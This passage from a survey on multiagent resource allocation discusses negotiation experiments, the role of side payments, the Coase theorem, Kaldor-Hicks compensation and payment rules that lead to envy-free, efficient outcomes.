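Agents don't need to solve any of these problems to trade, and Chevaleyre and colleagues stress that the participants don't have to check for convergence. The results matter more to designers, who can't expect to find a simple test that identifies every group of agents for which simple deals are enough.

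### Trading against the clock

Agents often have to stop negotiating long before they run out of beneficial deals, so it matters how much they gain in the time available. Sandholm tested TRACONET, his system of dispatch centres, on a week of real delivery data from five centres around Finland. Three belonged to one company and two to another, and the five centres had 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles in total. Each centre first planned its own routes with a quick approximate method. The centres then negotiated for thirty minutes, splitting the gain from each contract equally, and cut their transport costs considerably.

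In those thirty minutes, each centre went through its cycle of reading messages, bidding, awarding contracts and announcing new ones 100 to 200 times. It could make at most one announcement per cycle, so the five centres made no more than 1,000 between them, or little more than one per delivery. A delivery that no other centre wants at first can become attractive once the routes have changed, so the centres would have needed many more announcements to be sure of finding every worthwhile contract.

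Each contract also took several messages. A centre that announced a delivery to all four others could receive four bids, then send one award and three notices releasing the losing bidders from their commitments, for a total of twelve messages. Some centres received announcements faster than they could process them, and Sandholm solved this by having them ignore any older than a set limit.

Most of the reasoning went into working out costs. A centre's cost of taking on a delivery depends on which other deliveries it has, and therefore on which of its outstanding bids win. With ten outstanding bids there are 1,024 possible outcomes. The centres priced each bid as if none of their other bids would win, so they sometimes had to accept a delivery that had become unprofitable.

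Sandholm compared this with a version in which each centre could have only one announcement and one bid open at a time. Every centre's costs then fell steadily, without the occasional losses, but they fell less per cycle. The cycles were shorter because there were fewer messages to handle, so the difference is smaller when measured in elapsed time.

When time is short, it also matters which types of deal the agents try. In *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, Andersson and Sandholm (2000) studied the order in which agents should use the types in Sandholm's classification. The agents get stuck at a different allocation with each type, and with swaps or multiagent deals they quickly get stuck at a bad one. One likely reason swaps do badly is that they never change how many tasks an agent holds, so an agent with far too many can't reduce the number. Sandholm's combined type,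 which covers every possible deal, leads to the best allocation but can take impractically long.

In earlier simulations of agents trading tasks, when agents used only one type of deal, single-task deals gave the best results if there were many agents per task, and cluster deals, which move several tasks at once, did best if there were few. Agents who switched between types got significantly closer to the best allocation, and in less time, than agents who used only one. The best sequences alternated between single-task and cluster deals and used no other type.

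The number of deals of a given type didn't necessarily fall as the simulations went on, because one deal often made another worthwhile. In the running example, agent 2 would pay only 2 for $r_2$ when it holds nothing else, but up to 13 once it holds $r_1$. An agent that gives up on a type of deal after a few failed attempts may therefore miss gains that appear later.

Larger exchanges are more useful if agents have a good way to find them. The algorithm in *K-Swaps* is for cooperative agents, who want to reduce their team's total cost and so don't need side payments. It finds all the exchanges of several tasks among several agents, up to a chosen size, that would lower this cost. Each agent typically sends the others only a small part of its calculations. In experiments, these exchanges significantly improved the allocations produced by several existing methods. Self-interested agents could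 use the same exchanges if they shared the savings through payments, but each would then have a reason to misstate its costs.

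## How money separates the size of the total from its division

Endriss and colleagues give a simple example of what payments contribute to a deal. Agent 1 holds a single resource and values it at 4, while agent 2 values it at 7. If agent 2 can pay, any price between 4 and 7, such as 5.50, leaves both better off. If it can't, agent 1 has no reason to give the resource up, and the total value stays at 4 instead of rising to 7.

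The sale raises the total to 7 at any price in this range, so the price affects only how the two agents share the 7. Without money, the agents can't choose the shares separately from who holds the resource, because the holder has all its value.

### What agents can reach without money

Agents who can't pay each other need a slightly different rule for accepting deals. Endriss and colleagues assume that agents accept any "cooperatively rational" deal, meaning one that lowers the value of no agent's bundle and raises the value of at least one. Under this rule an agent will give away something it has no use for. With payments the rule is unnecessary, because the recipient can always pay a tiny sum.

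Any sequence of cooperatively rational deals ends at a Pareto optimal allocation, for much the same reason that trade with payments ends at the largest total. As long as the allocation isn't Pareto optimal, some deal would make at least one agent better off and none worse off, and the agents will accept it. But the lemma about deals and the total now holds in only one direction, since every acceptable deal raises the total but many deals that would raise it are not acceptable.

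Without money, seven of the nine allocations in the running example are Pareto optimal, so agents who start at one of them never trade. From the other two, they make one swap and stop at a total of 10 or 11. They have the maximum total of 17 only if agent 2 owns both resources at the start.

Removing money doesn't make the necessary deals simpler. Endriss and colleagues show that for every deal that agents can't split into independent parts, there is still a case where they need exactly that deal to reach a Pareto optimal allocation.

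Agents can reach the largest total without money if they agree closely enough about values. Suppose there are no synergies, and each agent values a resource at 1 if it needs it and at 0 if it doesn't. When the total is below its maximum, one agent holds a resource that it doesn't need and another agent does, and the holder loses nothing by giving it away. The same reasoning applies to the common scale of likes and dislikes described earlier, because only agents that don't like a resource ever have to give it up.

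Chevaleyre and colleagues proved that this class of valuations is maximal too. If even one agent's valuation departs from the common scale, one-resource deals without money can stop short of the largest total. This happens in the example at the start of this section, where agent 2 values the resource at 7, everyone else who likes it values it at 4, and agent 1 keeps it.

Pareto optimality is easier to guarantee than maximum total welfare. Suppose we also allow the valuation of an agent who cares only about $r_1$ and values it at an amount that isn't on the scale. This agent gives everything else away for free and never gives up $r_1$, so no trade involving $r_1$ could benefit both it and another agent. One-resource deals then still end at a Pareto optimal allocation, although total welfare may be below its maximum.

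### How much agents lose without money

Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, measured the loss in swap markets like the one described earlier, where each agent holds one resource. They scored allocations by rank, so with ten agents, an agent scores 10 for its favourite resource, 9 for its second choice, and so on down to 1 for its last.

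Their worst case is a chain of ten agents. Agent 1 owns its favourite resource. Agent 2 owns its second choice and would prefer only agent 1's resource. Agent 3 owns its third choice and would prefer only the resources of agents 1 and 2. The pattern continues to agent 10, who owns its last choice, so the total is 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. Agent 1 won't give up its favourite, so agent 2 can't improve and won't trade, so agent 3 can't improve either, and so on down the chain.

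However, if agent 1 accepted its second choice, which is agent 10's resource, each of the others could have its favourite and the total would be 99. Agent 1 would lose 1, and the others would together gain 45. If the scores were amounts of money, the others could pay agent 1 slightly more than 1, and all ten agents would gain.

The loss never exceeds half of the maximum. When no two agents want to swap, at least one agent in every pair ranks the other's resource below its own. An agent's score is 1 plus the number of resources it ranks below its own, so with $n$ agents the total is at least

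$$n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which is more than half of $n^2$, the total if everyone had their favourite. In the chain, even exchanges among all ten agents would not help, because agent 1 would refuse to take part. Damamme and colleagues conclude that no procedure that respects the agents' consent can offer a better guarantee than simple swaps.

The losses were much smaller in simulations. Starting from random rankings, swaps reached more than 90% of the highest total on average, and allowing exchanges among three agents added only about one percentage point. With single-peaked preferences, swaps reached more than 95%.

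However, with random rankings, swaps ended at a Pareto optimal allocation about 75% of the time for ten agents, 50% for fourteen, and almost never for thirty. An allocation can therefore be close to the highest total without being Pareto optimal.

Damamme and colleagues also used real people's rankings of types of sushi and of T-shirts. Swaps reached about 82% of the highest total for sushi and 92% for T-shirts, while the best allocation that left nobody worse off than at the start reached only 87% and 97%. For sushi, the lack of compensation therefore accounts for 13 of the 18 percentage points lost, and the restriction to swaps accounts for the other 5. Payments would help most when people's tastes overlap, as they do in these data, because exchanges that benefit both sides are then harder to find.

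### With payments, only the largest total is Pareto optimal

With quasi-linear utility and unlimited payments, an allocation with total $S$ is compatible with every possible division of $S$ among the agents. To see this, take any list of utilities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that add up to $S$, and set each agent's payment balance to

$$\pi(i) = v_i(A(i)) - x_i$$

This gives agent $i$ a utility of $x_i$. The balances sum to zero because the values and the utilities both add up to $S$.

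Suppose the agents are at an allocation with total welfare $S$, and another allocation has a larger total $S^*$. By the earlier lemma, some payments would make every participant better off if they moved to the second allocation, so the original outcome is not Pareto optimal, however the total is divided.

Conversely, suppose the allocation has the largest total. An outcome that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a larger sum of utilities. That is impossible, because the sum of utilities always equals the allocation's total. With payments, an outcome is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when its allocation has the largest total. In the running example, only one of the nine allocations meets this condition, whereas seven were Pareto optimal without money.

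Narahari (2012), in *The Quasilinear Environment*, states a slightly more general version that allows money to leave the group. An outcome is then Pareto optimal if and only if the allocation maximises the sum of values and the payments sum to zero. Money that leaves the group is wasted for the agents, because one of them could have kept it.

The proof in these lecture notes needs a small correction. To improve on an allocation that doesn't have the largest total, it compensates every agent except one, whose payment stays the same. In the one-resource example, agent 2 would get the resource for free and agent 1 would receive 4 that nobody pays. Agent 2 has to pay that 4, which still leaves it better off by 3 because it gains 7 in value.

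The equivalence also means that planners who measure welfare differently can choose the same allocation. Without money, a planner who wants the largest sum and a planner who wants to help the worst-off agent may choose different allocations. With payments, the most the worst-off agent can have is an equal share of the total, which is largest when the total is. In the running example, both planners would give agent 2 the two resources. The second planner would then have agent 2 pay 5⅔ to each of the others, so that all three have a utility of 5⅔. Even a planner who cared only about agent 3 would choose the same allocation, but with larger payments to agent 3.

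### Separating allocation from distribution

Governments face a similar choice about whether to consider efficiency and fairness together. The economist Richard Musgrave proposed treating them as the work of separate branches, one that allocates resources and another that distributes income, with a third for economic stability. Bergstrom (2002) shows in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture on this proposal, that the first two can work almost independently if utility is quasi-linear.

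Bergstrom's example involves a public good, which everyone can use at once, like street lighting. Two people have 3 units of a private good between them and can turn any part of it into the public good, one unit for one unit. Each person's utility is their own consumption of the private good plus the square root of the amount $Y$ of the public good. The sum of utilities is highest at $Y = 1$, where it equals 4 and 2 units of the private good are left to share. The allocation branch can supply one unit of the public good without knowing how the distribution branch will divide the remaining private good.

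Transfers are limited because nobody can consume a negative amount. With $Y = 1$, person 1 does best by getting both remaining units, which gives utilities of 3 and 1. Person 1 can do still better only if less of the public good is supplied. At $Y = 1/4$, person 1 can consume 2¾ units, and the utilities are 3¼ and ½. This outcome is Pareto optimal, but the sum is only 3¾. Pareto optimality is therefore equivalent to the largest total only if people can transfer as much as a division requires. In the theory of deals they always can, because payment balances have no limit.

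Without quasi-linear utility, the two branches may need to coordinate. Bergstrom gives an example in which Claude's utility is $X_C Y^2$ and Dorothy's is $X_D Y$, where $X_C$ and $X_D$ are their private consumption and $Y$ is the amount of the public good. If their combined wealth is $W$, and each unit of either good costs one unit of wealth, the efficient amount of the public good is $(W + X_C)/2$, which depends on how much Claude consumes. The efficient share of their wealth to spend on the public good is 60% if they have equal private consumption and 62.5% if Claude has twice as much as Dorothy.

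Bergstrom regards quasi-linear utility as unrealistic for public goods, because it implies that rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, which the evidence strongly refutes. The assumption is more plausible for deals that are small compared with the participants' wealth, such as a haulage company's trade in single deliveries.

### Initial ownership and the Coase theorem

In the one-resource example, if agent 2 owns the resource from the start, it keeps the resource and has a utility of 7, while agent 1 has 0. If agent 1 owns the resource and sells it to agent 2 for 5.50, agent 1 has 5.50 and agent 2 has 1.50. Agent 2 ends up with the resource either way, but initial ownership has a large effect on how much each agent benefits.

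Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, makes this argument about legal rights. In his example, cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle owner liable for damage, keeping the third steer costs the owner $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so the owner gives up $3 by keeping it. The steer costs the owner the same in both cases, so the herd is the same size.

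The law also doesn't affect whether a field is worth farming. Suppose a crop is worth $12 and costs $10 to grow, and the cattle destroy $3 of it. If the cattle owner is liable, the farmer collects $3 in damages and earns $2, so the cattle owner will offer between $2 and $3 for the farmer to leave the field empty. If the cattle owner is not liable, the farmer would get only $9 for a crop that costs $10, and so leaves the field empty without being paid to. In Coase's words, such a bargain would "merely alter the distribution of income and wealth".

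This idea became known as the Coase theorem, although Coase never stated a theorem. Medema (2011), in *The Coase Theorem*, traces the name to a 1966 textbook by the economist George Stigler and quotes more than a dozen versions, some of which contradict each other. Most versions claim that bargaining leads to an efficient allocation and that this allocation is the same whoever holds the rights at first. They usually assume that the rights are clearly defined and that bargaining costs nothing.

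In the theory of deals, the first claim is the convergence theorem. The second also holds if only one allocation has the largest total. If several do, the final allocation can depend on who owns the resource first. For example, if agents 1 and 2 both value the resource at 5, a sale has no surplus and the resource stays with its first owner. Some versions of the Coase theorem add the condition that wealth doesn't affect what people want, which quasi-linear utility guarantees. Medema also lists a version in which even the distribution of wealth stays the same, but this is false in the one-resource example, where agent 1 gets at least 4 if it owns the resource and nothing if it doesn't.

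Initial ownership matters much more when deals are costly. With a fee of 4 on every deal, agent 1 wouldn't sell to agent 2, because the sale's surplus is only 3. The total would be 4 if agent 1 was the first owner and 7 if agent 2 was. Whoever assigns the rights should therefore try to give them to the agent who values them most. Medema considers this closer to the message of Coase's article than the theorem is. Coase later compared studying a world without transaction costs to telling the future from the entrails of a goose.

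### Compensation that is possible and compensation that is paid

Since payments don't change the total, one could judge a change by the total alone and ignore whether the losers receive anything. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test of this kind in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes Kaldor's example, the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which harmed English landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought that economists could recommend the repeal, but that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question.

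They proposed the test because they doubted that different people's satisfaction could be added up. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compares such adding to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The theory of deals avoids the problem by assuming that all agents measure value in the same money.

Under that assumption, a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test exactly when it has a positive surplus. By the lemma, these are also exactly the changes that some payments would make acceptable to everyone involved. But taking the resource from agent 1 and giving it to agent 2 without any payment also passes. The total rises from 4 to 7, and agent 2 could have paid agent 1 more than 4, but agent 1 ends up with nothing. The result is even Pareto optimal, because nobody can help agent 1 except at agent 2's expense.

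The test can contradict itself when there is more than one good and no common money. In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky constructed a case in which both a change and its reversal pass the test. This can't happen in the theory of deals, because the total can't rise both when agents make a change and when they undo it. The New Palgrave entry notes that the contradiction also disappears if there is only one good, a common assumption in the economic analysis of law.

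Economists sometimes credit Vilfredo Pareto with an early version of the test. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that Pareto argued the opposite in the 1894 article on which this credit rests, where he held that compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody actually pays it. Individually rational deals meet this stricter standard because the payments are part of the deal, and a seller that doesn't get enough money keeps the resource.

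### What consent rules out

An agent never accepts a deal that lowers its utility, so it never ends up with less than the value of its initial bundle. This is the only limit on how the agents can divide the largest total, provided that the initial allocation isn't already the best one. A single deal that moves them to the best allocation, with suitable payments, can divide that total in any way that gives each agent more than it started with.

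The amount left to bargain over is therefore the largest total minus the initial total. In the one-resource example, agent 1 starts with 4 and the largest total is 7, so the agents bargain over 3. In the running example the largest total is 17. If agent 1 initially holds both resources, it is guaranteed at least 8, which leaves 9. If agent 2 holds both, the initial total is already 17, so the others get nothing. The closer the initial total is to the largest total, the more the initial ownership determines the final division.

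Whether the agents would accept an equal division of 17 depends on ownership in the same way. If agent 1 starts with both resources, it won't accept 5⅔, because it already has 8. If it starts with $r_1$ and agent 2 with $r_2$, their initial utilities are 5 and 2, so all three agents would be better off with 5⅔. But agents 1 and 2 can reach the best allocation without agent 3, so they have no reason to give it anything.

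Hicks made a similar distinction in a footnote. From any starting point that isn't optimal, society can reach several optima without harming anyone, because people can divide the gain in different ways. Many other optima would leave somebody worse off than at the start, though society could reach them without harm from other starting points.

Chevaleyre and colleagues use the one-resource example to show that requiring agents to consent to a deal can rule out every fair division. They call a division fair if it is envy-free, meaning that no agent would swap both its bundle and its payment balance with another. Suppose agent 2 gets the resource for a price $p$. Agent 1 then has a utility of $p$ and would have $4 - p$ in agent 2's place, so it feels no envy if $p$ is at least 2. Agent 2 has $7 - p$ and would have $p$ in agent 1's place, so it feels no envy if $p$ is at most 3.50. However, agent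 1 won't sell for less than 4, so agent 2 will feel envy at any price agent 1 accepts.

| Price | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 | Who refuses the deal? | Who would envy the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | agent 1 | agent 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | agent 1 | nobody |
| 5.50 | 5.50 | 1.50 | nobody | agent 2 |
| 8 | 8 | −1 | agent 2 | agent 2 |

The utilities add up to 7 in every row, so all four outcomes are Pareto optimal. The two ranges don't overlap, so no price is both acceptable to agent 1 and free of envy. Starting with agent 2 as the owner doesn't help, because agent 2 would keep the resource without paying and agent 1 would envy agent 2. To solve this, Chevaleyre and colleagues have the agents make an initial payment that some of them would not accept voluntarily.

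The conflict comes from one agent owning the resource at the start. Suppose instead that nobody owns it yet and a coin toss will decide who gets it unless the two agents agree otherwise. If they judge a gamble by its average value, the toss is worth 2 to agent 1 and 3.50 to agent 2. Agent 1 will let agent 2 have the resource for any price above 2, and agent 2 will pay anything below 3.50, so every price they could agree on is free of envy.

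## Payment rules that end without envy

Every price that suits both sides of a deal leads to the same total, so a system designer can choose prices for other reasons, such as fairness. A payment rule fixes in advance how the agents share the surplus of each deal. The two simplest rules come from the proof that a deal is acceptable exactly when it raises the total. Under both, an agent pays its gain in value from the deal minus a share of the surplus $S$. Under the local rule, or locally uniform payment function (LUPF), each of the $k$ participants gets a share of $S/k$, and nobody else pays or receives anything. Under the global rule (GUPF), each of the $n$ agents gets a share of $S/n$, including bystanders, who receive it as a payment. With two agents, the rules are identical.

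### How equal the outcomes are

Under the global rule, every deal raises all agents' utilities by the same amount, so the gaps between agents never change. The local rule can widen the gaps, because some agents trade more than others. In *How Equitable is Rational Negotiation?*, Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2006) measured this effect in simulations by comparing the worst-off agent's final utility, including money, with an equal share of the largest possible total utility, which is the most the worst-off agent could have.

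In the first experiments, five agents with no synergies between resources traded one resource at a time. Under the local rule, the worst-off agent ended with about 70% of an equal share when there were 60 resources, and 83% when there were 150. Estivie and colleagues then tried a rule that favours the poorer trader as much as possible while leaving the richer one slightly better off. This raised the figures to 84% and 96%.

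Richer agents refuse to trade under a rule that gives both traders exactly the same utility after each deal, though such a rule would seem fairer still. Suppose a deal lowers the value of agent 1's bundle from 3 to 2 and raises that of agent 2's from 1 to 3. The surplus is 1, but equal utilities would leave agent 1 with 2.50, less than it had. With 150 resources, this rule blocked so many deals that the agents reached only half of the largest total, and the worst-off agent had 16% of an equal share.

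Estivie and colleagues had reason to think these refusals might help, since refusing a deal sometimes keeps agents from getting stuck at a low total. In their example, agent 2 holds two resources worth 100 to it, and could sell $r_2$ either to agent 1, for a surplus of 2, or to agent 3, for a surplus of 101. The first sale leaves the agents stuck at a total of 104, while the second brings the total to 201. If the traders must end up equal, agent 2 refuses the first sale, because it would have 51 afterwards, and accepts the second, which leaves it with 100.50. In the simulations, however, this advantage didn't make up for the useful deals that agents missed.

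The local rule looked worse when there were synergies. Randomly drawn values seldom put agents in conflict, so Estivie and colleagues switched to a program that generates realistic bids for testing auctions. With 15 resources, going from two agents to three cut the worst-off agent's utility by 65%, although an equal share of the total fell by only a third. With three agents, unlike with two, every bilateral deal leaves one agent out.

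### Levelling the start

If the global rule preserves the gaps between agents, then agents who start with equal utilities stay equal. Chevaleyre and colleagues built their 2007 theorem on this. Before trading from the initial allocation $A_0$, every agent makes a one-off payment of

$$\pi_0(i) = v_i(A_0) - \frac{sw(A_0)}{n}$$

In effect, each agent pays the full value of its bundle into a pot, and the agents then divide the pot equally. The net payments sum to zero and leave everyone with the same utility.

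The theorem also needs an assumption about preferences. A valuation is supermodular if, for any two bundles $B$ and $C$,

$$v(B \cup C) \ge v(B) + v(C) - v(B \cap C)$$

A supermodular valuation is defined like a modular one, but with "at least" in place of "equals", so a resource adds at least as much value to a larger bundle as to a smaller one contained in it. Resources may complement each other, like a left and a right shoe, but they can't partly duplicate each other. If all valuations are supermodular, the empty bundle is worth 0 to every agent, and the agents have made the initial payment, then any sequence of individually rational deals under the global rule ends in a state that is envy-free and efficient, meaning that total welfare is as large as possible.

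The proof rests on an equation that holds after every deal. Each agent's payment balance equals the value of its own bundle minus an equal share of the total:

$$\pi(i) = v_i(A) - \frac{sw(A)}{n}$$

It holds at the start because of the initial payment. If it holds at $A$ and the agents make a deal to $A'$, the new balance is

$$v_i(A) - \frac{sw(A)}{n} + \left[v_i(A') - v_i(A)\right] - \frac{sw(A') - sw(A)}{n} = v_i(A') - \frac{sw(A')}{n}$$

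So it holds at $A'$ too, and every agent always has a utility of $sw(A)/n$.

Equal utilities don't yet rule out envy, because agents judge each other's bundles by their own values. If agent $i$ took over agent $j$'s bundle and balance, its utility would be

$$v_i(A(j)) - v_j(A(j)) + \frac{sw(A)}{n}$$

Agent $i$ therefore envies $j$ exactly when it values $j$'s bundle more than $j$ does. By the convergence theorem, trade ends at an allocation $A^*$ with the largest total. Giving $j$'s bundle to $i$ can't raise that total, so

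$$v_i(A^*(i)) + v_j(A^*(j)) \ge v_i(A^*(i) \cup A^*(j)) \ge v_i(A^*(i)) + v_i(A^*(j))$$

The second step uses supermodularity. Cancelling $v_i(A^*(i))$ leaves $v_j(A^*(j)) \ge v_i(A^*(j))$, so $i$ doesn't envy $j$, which completes the proof.

The example with one resource, which agent 1 owns and values at 4 and agent 2 values at 7, shows how the payments add up:

| | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 |
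|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 |
| After agent 1 pays 2 to agent 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After agent 2 buys the resource for 5.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The initial payment doesn't remove envy by itself. Agent 2 still envies agent 1, whose position it values at 7 − 2 = 5. The two then agree on a sale at 5.50, so the net price is 5.50 − 2 = 3.50, the highest price free of envy.

Agent 1 would refuse the initial payment if it could, since it ends with 3.50 instead of 4. No price in this example is both acceptable to agent 1 and free of envy, so some step has to go against its interests. In general, an agent loses from the whole procedure if it values its initial bundle at more than an equal share of the maximum total welfare. This happens to agent 1 in the running example if it starts with both resources. Chevaleyre and colleagues (2017) assume that the initial allocation is random and gives nobody any special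 rights, which makes equal sharing easier to defend.

The procedure needs very little central information because the participants can compute all payments from their own gains and losses and the number of agents. Bystanders only receive money. If valuations are modular, one-resource deals are enough. The 2017 paper also proves that no other payment scheme based only on how much each agent's value changes in the deal gives this guarantee for all supermodular valuations. If agents have identical valuations, those with lower utility envy those with higher utility, so they must all end up with equal utility. Since any deal might be the last, payments have to keep their utilities equal throughout.

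### When resources duplicate each other

Suppose agent 1 values $r_1$ at 10, $r_2$ at 9 and both together at 10, while agent 2 values any non-empty bundle at 5. The largest total is 15, with $r_1$ going to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 2. To split this equally, agent 1 pays 2.50 to agent 2, leaving each with 7.50. But agent 1 envies agent 2, because $r_2$ and the 2.50 would be worth 11.50 to it. Agent 2 gets $r_2$, even though agent 1 values it more, only because agent 1 gains nothing from a second resource.

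A smaller payment would avoid the problem. If agent 1 pays $x$, it does not envy agent 2 when $10 - x \ge 9 + x$, and agent 2 does not envy agent 1 when $5 + x \ge 5 - x$. Any payment between 0 and 0.50 meets both conditions but leaves the two utilities far from equal.

With such valuations, a deal can even create envy. If agent 1 starts with both resources, it makes an initial payment of 5, which leaves both agents with a utility of 5 and no envy. Agent 2 then buys $r_2$ for 2.50 under the global rule. Both utilities rise to 7.50, but agent 1 now envies agent 2.

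Equal shares can be free of envy even when valuations aren't all supermodular. In the running example, the two resources partly duplicate each other for agent 3, so its valuation isn't supermodular. Still, no agent envies another, because agent 2 ends up with both resources and values the pair more than anyone else does.

The 2017 paper contains a theorem that no class larger than the supermodular valuations keeps the guarantee, but its proof uses an example with two resources, and the claim fails with three or more. Aziz (2020), in *Achieving Envy-freeness and Equitability with Monetary Transfers*, showed that equal shares remove envy if valuations are superadditive, meaning that $v(B \cup C) \ge v(B) + v(C)$ whenever $B$ and $C$ don't overlap. The proof above needs only this condition, because two agents' bundles never overlap. The two conditions are equivalent with two resources, but not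 with three. For example, an agent might need any two of three identical parts to build a machine and have no use for the third. Its valuation is superadditive but not supermodular, since the second part adds the full value of the machine and the third adds nothing.

Aziz also points out that the allocation doesn't have to maximise total welfare, as long as no agent could raise the total by taking over another agent's whole bundle. Giving everything to the agent that values the full set most and sharing that value equally meets this condition without any negotiation. Equal utilities without envy are therefore easy to achieve on their own but difficult to combine with the largest total.

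### Trading without the initial payment

Agents who insist on gaining from every step will not make the initial payment, so Chevaleyre and colleagues simulated what happens without it. Twenty agents traded between 50 and 500 resources one at a time. Each agent valued 50 of the resources at between 1 and 100 each and the rest at zero. Valuations were additive, so trade always reached the largest possible total welfare.

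On average, 19 of the 20 agents were envious at the start. In a typical run with 150 resources under the local rule, trade ended after about 320 deals, with almost no envy left. Envy fell on average, but not with every deal.

The exceptions come from agents outside the deal, who may now like one of the two traders' positions better than before. Between the traders themselves, a deal always reduces envy if valuations are additive. For example, when agent 2 buys the single resource for 5.50 without any initial payment, its utility rises from 0 to 1.50, and the value it puts on agent 1's position falls from 7 to 5.50. Its envy therefore drops by 3, from 7 to 4, which is twice its gain from the deal.

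The more resources there were, the fewer agents were envious at the end, and with many resources envy almost disappeared. Chevaleyre and colleagues attribute this partly to the way they drew the values. An agent that cares about 50 resources values around five of them at 90 or more, and when there are 500 resources, it is unlikely that anyone else wants the same five as much. People dividing an inheritance probably agree more about which items are valuable, so the result may not carry over to them. The global rule led to slightly less envy than the local one, and got there faster.

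Agents could also look for deals that both benefit all participants and reduce envy. Deciding whether such a deal exists is NP-complete, but so is deciding whether any acceptable deal exists, which means the extra condition doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

### Agents who can't all see each other

So far, any group of agents could make a deal, and any agent could envy any other. *Allocating Goods on a Graph to Eliminate Envy* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2007) drops both assumptions by placing the agents in a network. A group can make a deal only if all its members are directly linked to each other, and an agent can envy only those it is linked to.

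This can leave total welfare far below its maximum. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are in a line, and agent 1 holds a resource that is worth 1 to it, 0 to agent 2 and 100 to agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 can't deal with each other, and agent 2 won't buy a resource it has no use for, because a myopic agent doesn't plan to resell. Total welfare stays at 1 instead of rising to 100.

But the theorem about envy still holds. With supermodular valuations, the initial payment and the global rule, trade within the network always ends in a state where no agent envies anyone it can see. The proof compares only two agents at a time. If $i$ and $j$ have a link, they could have made a deal that gave both bundles to $i$, and since trade stopped, that deal would not have raised total welfare. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

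In the example, the initial payment leaves each agent with a utility of ⅓. Agents 2 and 3 each have ⅓ in money, so they don't envy each other, and agent 2 doesn't want agent 1's resource at any price. Agent 3 would value agent 1's position at 100 − ⅔ = 99⅓, so the outcome is envy-free only because agent 3 can't see agent 1. This kind of fairness is therefore much weaker than the original one.

The payments give a share of each surplus even to agents with no network link to the traders, and Chevaleyre and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. Suppose nobody has paid anything yet and agent 3 has no use for any resource. If agent 1 buys something from agent 2, agent 2 now has money, and agent 3 envies agent 2. Preventing this would require a payment to agent 3, even though it has no link to agent 1 and isn't part of the deal.

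### A fair share by one's own measure

Envy-freeness compares agents with each other, while an older standard, proportionality, only requires that each agent get at least $1/n$ of the value it places on the full set of resources. In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure that gives each agent exactly this share, then splits whatever remains of the largest achievable total value equally. The shares never add up to more than that total, because it is at least as high as the value any one agent places on the full set.

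The 2017 paper turns this into a payment scheme for negotiation. The agents use the global rule again but make a different initial payment. With $R$ the full set of resources, it is

$$\pi_0(i) = v_i(A_0) - \frac{v_i(R)}{n} - \frac{1}{n}\left[sw(A_0) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j(R)\right]$$

Any sequence of individually rational deals then ends in a state that is efficient and proportional. This result does not require supermodularity. However, proportionality is a rather weak standard when resources duplicate each other, because a small bundle may already give an agent its proportional share.

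In the one-resource example, the agents are entitled to 2 and 3.50. The largest total is 7, so they split the remaining 1.50 equally and end with 2.75 and 4.25. Agent 1 first pays 2.75 to agent 2 and then sells it the resource for 5.50, for a net price of 2.75. The outcome is also free of envy here, but it need not be with more agents. Chevaleyre and colleagues give an example with three agents and four resources. Agent 1 values two of the resources at 5 each, agent 3 values the other two at 5 each, and agent 2 values each of the four at 4 but the full set at 18. The total is largest, at 20, when agent 2 holds no resources. Under Knaster's scheme, agents 1 and 3 end with about 5.78 each, while agent 2 gets about 8.44 in money, so agent 1 envies agent 2.

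Equal shares, which are 6⅔ each in this example, remove the envy and are also proportional. Equal shares are always proportional, because an equal share of the largest total is never less than $1/n$ of what an agent would get from holding everything. Knaster's scheme therefore isn't needed to guarantee proportionality, but it gives a larger share to agents who place a higher value on the full set, which only some people will find fairer.

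### Money from outside

All the payments so far came from the agents themselves. Other research looks at how much outside money is needed to divide, without envy, items that nobody owns yet. Since there are no initial owners, nobody can refuse a deal to protect what they have. The amount of money needed depends on the scale of the values, so researchers usually assume that a single item adds at most one dollar to the value of any bundle.

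Halpern and Shah showed in 2019 that subsidies can remove all envy from a given division into bundles exactly when no reshuffling of the bundles among the agents would raise the total value. It is easy to check that this condition is necessary. Let $s_i$ be the subsidy to agent $i$, and $v_i(A(i))$ the agent's value for its own bundle. If agent $i$ doesn't envy agent $j$, it values $j$'s bundle at no more than $v_i(A(i)) + s_i - s_j$. If we reshuffle the bundles and add up these inequalities for all agents, every subsidy appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The subsidies cancel, so the new total can't be higher than the old one.

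An allocation with the largest total welfare always passes this test, so payments can remove envy from it whatever the agents' valuations. These payments are harder to compute than equal shares, because envy accumulates along chains. Suppose agent 2 needs 0.50 to stop envying agent 3, and agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at 0.60 more than its own. Agent 1 then needs 1.10, because agent 2's bundle now comes with a payment of 0.50. The smallest payment that works for an agent is the largest sum of these value differences along any chain starting from it. Computing this requires knowing how agents value each other's bundles, which the participants in a single deal can't work out from their own gains and losses.

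*One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* (Brustle, Dippel and colleagues, 2019) proves that when valuations are additive and no agent values any item at more than one dollar, paying each agent at most one dollar is enough to remove envy. At least one agent needs no payment, so the total is at most $n-1$ dollars. This total cannot be reduced in general, because if there is a single item that everyone values at one dollar, each of the $n-1$ agents without it needs a dollar. The items are allocated in rounds until they run out, with each agent getting one item per round, matched to maximise the total value of that round.

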